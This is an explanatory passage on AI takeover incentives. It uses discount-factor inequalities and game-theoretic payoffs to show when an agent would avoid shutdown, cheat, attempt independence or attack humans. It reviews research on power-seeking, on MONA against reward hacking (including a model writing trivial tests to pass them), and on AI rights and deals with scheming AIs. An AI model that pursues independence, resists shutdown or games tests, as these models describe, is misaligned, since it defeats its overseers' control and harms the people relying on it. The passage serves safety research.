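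Suppose this agent could also cheat its customers once for an extra 3, after which its owner would delete it. The agent would then cheat if δ is below 0.75 and attempt independence if δ is above 0.89, so it would behave well only if δ is between these values.

As δ approaches 1, the cost c stops mattering because the agent incurs it only once, and the agent just compares pX with h. If h is at least pX, the attempt isn't worthwhile at any δ. The table keeps X = 5 and c = 1.

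| Chance of success | δ above which the attempt pays, if h = 1 | Honest income that deters the attempt at every δ |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | never | 0.25 |
| 20% | never | 1.00 |
| 25% | 0.89 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 2.50 |
| 90% | 0.36 | 4.50 |

A long horizon is therefore harmless in an agent that would almost certainly fail. But an agent that expects its chances of success to improve has a reason to wait, and it would behave well in the meantime, much as the opportunist did on its first 16 jobs.

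The reason δ is low also matters. The daily trader with a 1% chance of replacement each day values an honest income of 1 per day at only 97. Suppose a successful attempt would bring in the same income but end the risk of replacement. Success would then be worth about 3,829, and with c = 1 the attempt would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 2.6%. Without any risk of replacement, honest income would be worth 3,830 and the attempt would never be worthwhile. An owner who frequently replaces agents makes honest work less valuable to them, and may make independence more attractive.

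### How many goals favour staying switched on?

So far we have assumed that the agent wants the prize. Critics of this kind of worry reply that a machine would not seek power unless someone built in an instinct for it.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied the question without assuming that agents have any instincts. They used Markov decision processes, which are models made up of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. They asked which actions would be best for most possible reward functions.

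Suppose an agent can let its owner shut it down, or walk down a corridor and then settle for good in room A or room B. There are six ways to assign the rewards 5, 3 and 1 to shutdown and the two rooms, and shutdown gets the 5 in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. Any three different numbers give the same result. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would have the highest reward in only one in 1,001 assignments.

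Turner and colleagues define a state's POWER as roughly the reward per period that an agent could obtain from that state onward, averaged over many possible goals. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose which of two other states to stay in permanently has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

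The discount factor affects how much these options matter. At δ = 0, the agent in the example compares shutdown only with the corridor, and if rewards are random, each is better half the time. The rooms beyond the corridor affect its choice only if it gives some weight to later periods.

Turner and colleagues prove that, for every δ from 0 to 1, keeping more options open tends to be optimal for most goals. This requires a demanding kind of symmetry, in which the futures available after one action match, step by step, some of those available after the other. At δ = 1, only where the agent can end up matters, so the result holds in many more environments. Their result about avoiding shutdown is for δ = 1. An action that gains more POWER at δ = 1 also does so when δ is close enough to 1, but they leave open whether such actions are still optimal for most goals. They conjecture that agents with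 δ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

The theorems apply to optimal behaviour in finite environments that the agent can observe fully. Trained systems rarely behave optimally and usually observe only part of their environment. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for such systems too, but have not proved it.

Counting goals also doesn't show how likely an agent is to seek power, because developers don't pick reward functions at random. A developer who wants an agent to accept shutdown can reward it for that. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that don't favour harmful power-seeking. The δ near 1 that developers use in training also usually applies only within a single episode.

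Even within the theory, more POWER doesn't always make an action the better choice. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example at δ = 1 where going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet going north is optimal for only a third of goals. POWER also measures an agent's own options, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when gaining it would disempower others.

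The theorems show that an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without any drive for power, which answers the critics' point about instinct. They don't give a value for p, the chance of success, or estimate how likely any trained system is to avoid shutdown.

### Training an agent to look one step ahead

If the danger comes from weighing later rewards, a developer could train an agent to ignore them. At δ = 0, the left-hand side of the inequality is −c, so an attempt at independence is never worthwhile for the agent. But a myopic agent also has no reason to protect its reputation or to do work whose benefits come later.

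Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a way to keep some of the benefits of foresight. Each step the agent takes earns an immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step has improved the agent's prospects. The training algorithm adjusts each step using only that step's total and ignores everything the agent earns later.

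In the translation agency, skipping the final check saves 6 today but loses a client worth 9.77 at the agency's discount rate. Under MONA, an overseer who foresaw the loss could subtract 9.77 from the approval score for skipping the check. Training would then favour running the check even with the agent's δ at 0, because the score would already include the future loss. This works only as well as the overseer can predict such losses.

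MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to earn a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all its later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only its current state, reward and approval. A MONA agent can still gain by making its current step look better than it is, so MONA does not address sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear.

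In the main experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a reward for tests that were valid and correct, whether or not they were thorough. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 1, but the program then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. Ordinary training at δ = 1 favours trivial tests, because their total reward is 2 rather than 1.6. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the reward for the tests, which is the same in both cases, so it gives the model no reason to make them trivial.

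The actual results followed this pattern. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, and earned high rewards but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards during training but wrote much better programs. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times.

The MONA experiments also included a loan-approval task where the model was not supposed to use applicants' nationality, and a simple grid world where the agent could interfere with the sensor that determined its reward. Ordinary training produced reward hacking in both, and MONA did not. However, if the approval score depended on what actually happened after a step, reward hacking could return even though the training was myopic. To avoid this, the overseer has to predict the results of a step without waiting to see them.

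These experiments were designed to give the agent an incentive to misbehave, and those with language models had only two steps. They are good evidence that MONA removes a particular incentive when that incentive is known to exist, but weaker evidence about long tasks, where an overseer would have to judge each of hundreds of steps only by how promising it looked.

MONA's main drawback is that it can make an agent less capable. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. No human overseer would have approved it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned to play it. Farquhar and colleagues see MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate. They don't recommend it for today's systems, because they think the harm these could do is still limited.

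Myopic training also does not guarantee a myopic agent. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, that character may pursue reward hacks that its training did not encourage.

### Giving an agent something to lose

The inequality suggests another remedy, leaving the agent's horizon long and raising its income from honest behaviour. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Such rights could not restrain a truly myopic agent, because it places no value on future income, so a developer can't rely on both these rights and MONA to restrain the same agent.

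They mean AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can anticipate what people will do, and that might win a conflict but are not sure to. Under current law, a company owns its AI and may delete or retrain it at will, and the AI keeps nothing it earns. For such an AI, h is close to zero. In the first example, the attempt is worthwhile when δ is above 0.89 if h is 1, but when δ is above only 0.44 if h is 0. Legal penalties deter the AI little, because it already expects to lose everything.

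Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with the following payoffs, with the humans' payoff listed first. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. For the AI, attacking means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their goals.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

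This is a prisoner's dilemma, but grim trigger can't help because an attack ends the game and leaves no later round for punishment.

A right not to be deleted can give an AI reason to obey, but only under some payoffs. Suppose humans could still make the AI work for them, and the law guaranteed it 1,500 if it obeyed. The AI would prefer that to the 1,000 it gets from mutual attack, and humans would keep 3,500. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no guarantee would work. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey, leaving humans with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. Every improvement in the guarantee also leaves humans with less, so the AI has reason to expect them to withdraw it.

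Humans and an AI can both benefit from trade. For example, humans might offer computing time, and the AI might develop a vaccine in return. Courts can enforce small exchanges like this, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because the courts might not survive to enforce it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, and an attack ends all future exchanges. They calculate that after 1,667 rounds, trade has given each side more than the 5,000 from a successful attack.

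### How patient would both sides have to be?

With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but if δ is below 0.9994, no number of rounds is enough.

| Frequency of trade, with a 10% yearly discount rate | Present value of trade |
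|---|---|
| Weekly | 1,644 |
| Daily | 11,490 |
| Daily, with a 1% chance each day that trade ends | 291 |

Each side has to meet this condition at every point in the relationship. The 1,667-round calculation doesn't show this, because it sets an attacker's total payoff at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if its earlier earnings disappeared. An attacker that kept those earnings would compare the prize only with future trade. If both sides knew when trade would end, they would attack before then, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their result needs a game with no fixed end.

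Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. If daily trade is worth 11,490, a side does better to cooperate when it is at least about 13% sure that the other will. If trade is worth 5,100, it has to be 91% sure. Cooperation is risk-dominant only if trade is worth at least 6,000. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting rights early, while AI systems are still weak, partly as a costly signal that humans intend to cooperate.

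In their model, patience favours peace because the prize is a lump sum and trade is a continuing income. In the inequality for the single attempt, both are continuing incomes. If an AI could invest the 5,000 it seized and earn 0.1% a day, it would receive 5 a day, more than the 3 from trade. A very patient AI would then keep the peace only if its chance of success were 60% or less. The effect of patience therefore depends heavily on whether the prize is a stock to be used up or a source of lasting income, which can't be determined from either model.

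### What keeps trade worthwhile?

Salib and Goldstein give two reasons why a capable AI might still be better off with peace. One is that war destroys resources. If it would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning the rest, each could expect 40% on average, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each of them more.

The other reason is comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of work, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might still hire them for jobs that would otherwise take up its scarce computer chips. The argument fails if the AI is short of something people also need. If energy were its main constraint, for example, it would have a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

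Rights could also make an attack more likely to succeed, because an AI could use its earnings to become more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would make the rights conditional on duties, such as not improving its own capabilities without human oversight and not buying weapons or political influence. They also advise against giving AI systems rights to privacy or to copy themselves. In the inequality, these limits keep p low, and trade keeps h high.

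They conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because without rights a conflict with a moderately powerful AI is almost certain. That follows from the payoffs they assume, but they acknowledge that the situation might not be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who expects companies to keep control of such AIs by ordinary means would see more risk in letting the AIs build up wealth.

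As evidence that trade promotes peace, Salib and Goldstein cite a study of Indian cities that found less religious conflict today in those where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. They also cite an experiment in which Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Both studies concern people, who can't copy themselves or stop needing trading partners within a few years, as a powerful AI agent might.

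### Would humans keep their promises?

An AI will give less weight to a promise it doubts. Suppose humans promise the agent in the first example an income of 2 per period, but it thinks there is only a 50% chance that they will pay. The promise is then worth an expected 1 per period, so the attempt is again worthwhile if δ is above 0.89.

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans who broke their contracts with AIs would lose the gains from trade. But humans don't decide as one player, and a company that deletes its AI gets the whole benefit while bearing only part of the risk of retaliation. Humans might also attack early if they expected the AI to become stronger than them.

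Some researchers propose private deals that wouldn't need a new legal system. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over, but could help people stop more dangerous ones built later. It also recommends more generous terms to make up for the AI's doubts about being paid. In the earlier table, an agent with a 5% chance of success needs a guaranteed income of 0.25, or a promise of 0.50 if it thinks it has only a 50% chance of being paid. At a 90% chance of success, the same doubt raises the required income from 4.5 to 9, which is more than the prize. Such deals are therefore affordable only while the agent is weak.

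How much it takes to buy off an agent also depends on how much the agent values great wealth. A comment on *Making deals with early schemers* points out that an AI with diminishing returns to resources could be bought off with very little. If it valued resources by their square root, a prize 100 times its honest income would be worth only ten times as much to it. Even a very patient agent would then need a 10% chance of success, rather than 1%, for the attempt to be worthwhile.

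An AI would find it hard to check whether humans meant what they said. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* attributes this to how much control humans have over what an AI knows. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* offers wording that a company could adopt to make its promises more believable, but acknowledges that another approach may be better. The company could later abandon the policy, and the AI would probably learn about it from the company. An independent foundation could hold the promised payment instead, but somebody would need the power to sue trustees who neglected the AI's interests.

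*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* favours deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, because they rely less on long-term promises. Quick payment also avoids discounting. But once the agent has been paid, it no longer risks losing that payment by behaving badly. A quick deal can therefore buy a particular service, such as information about another system, but lasting good behaviour requires continuing income.

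The payment must also be something the AI wants. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks what that would be. The models' shifting answers about whether they prefer money now or later suggest that asking them may not settle the question. Accepting a deal would not prove that the payment had changed an AI's plans either, because an agent that still intended to make the attempt would also take the money.
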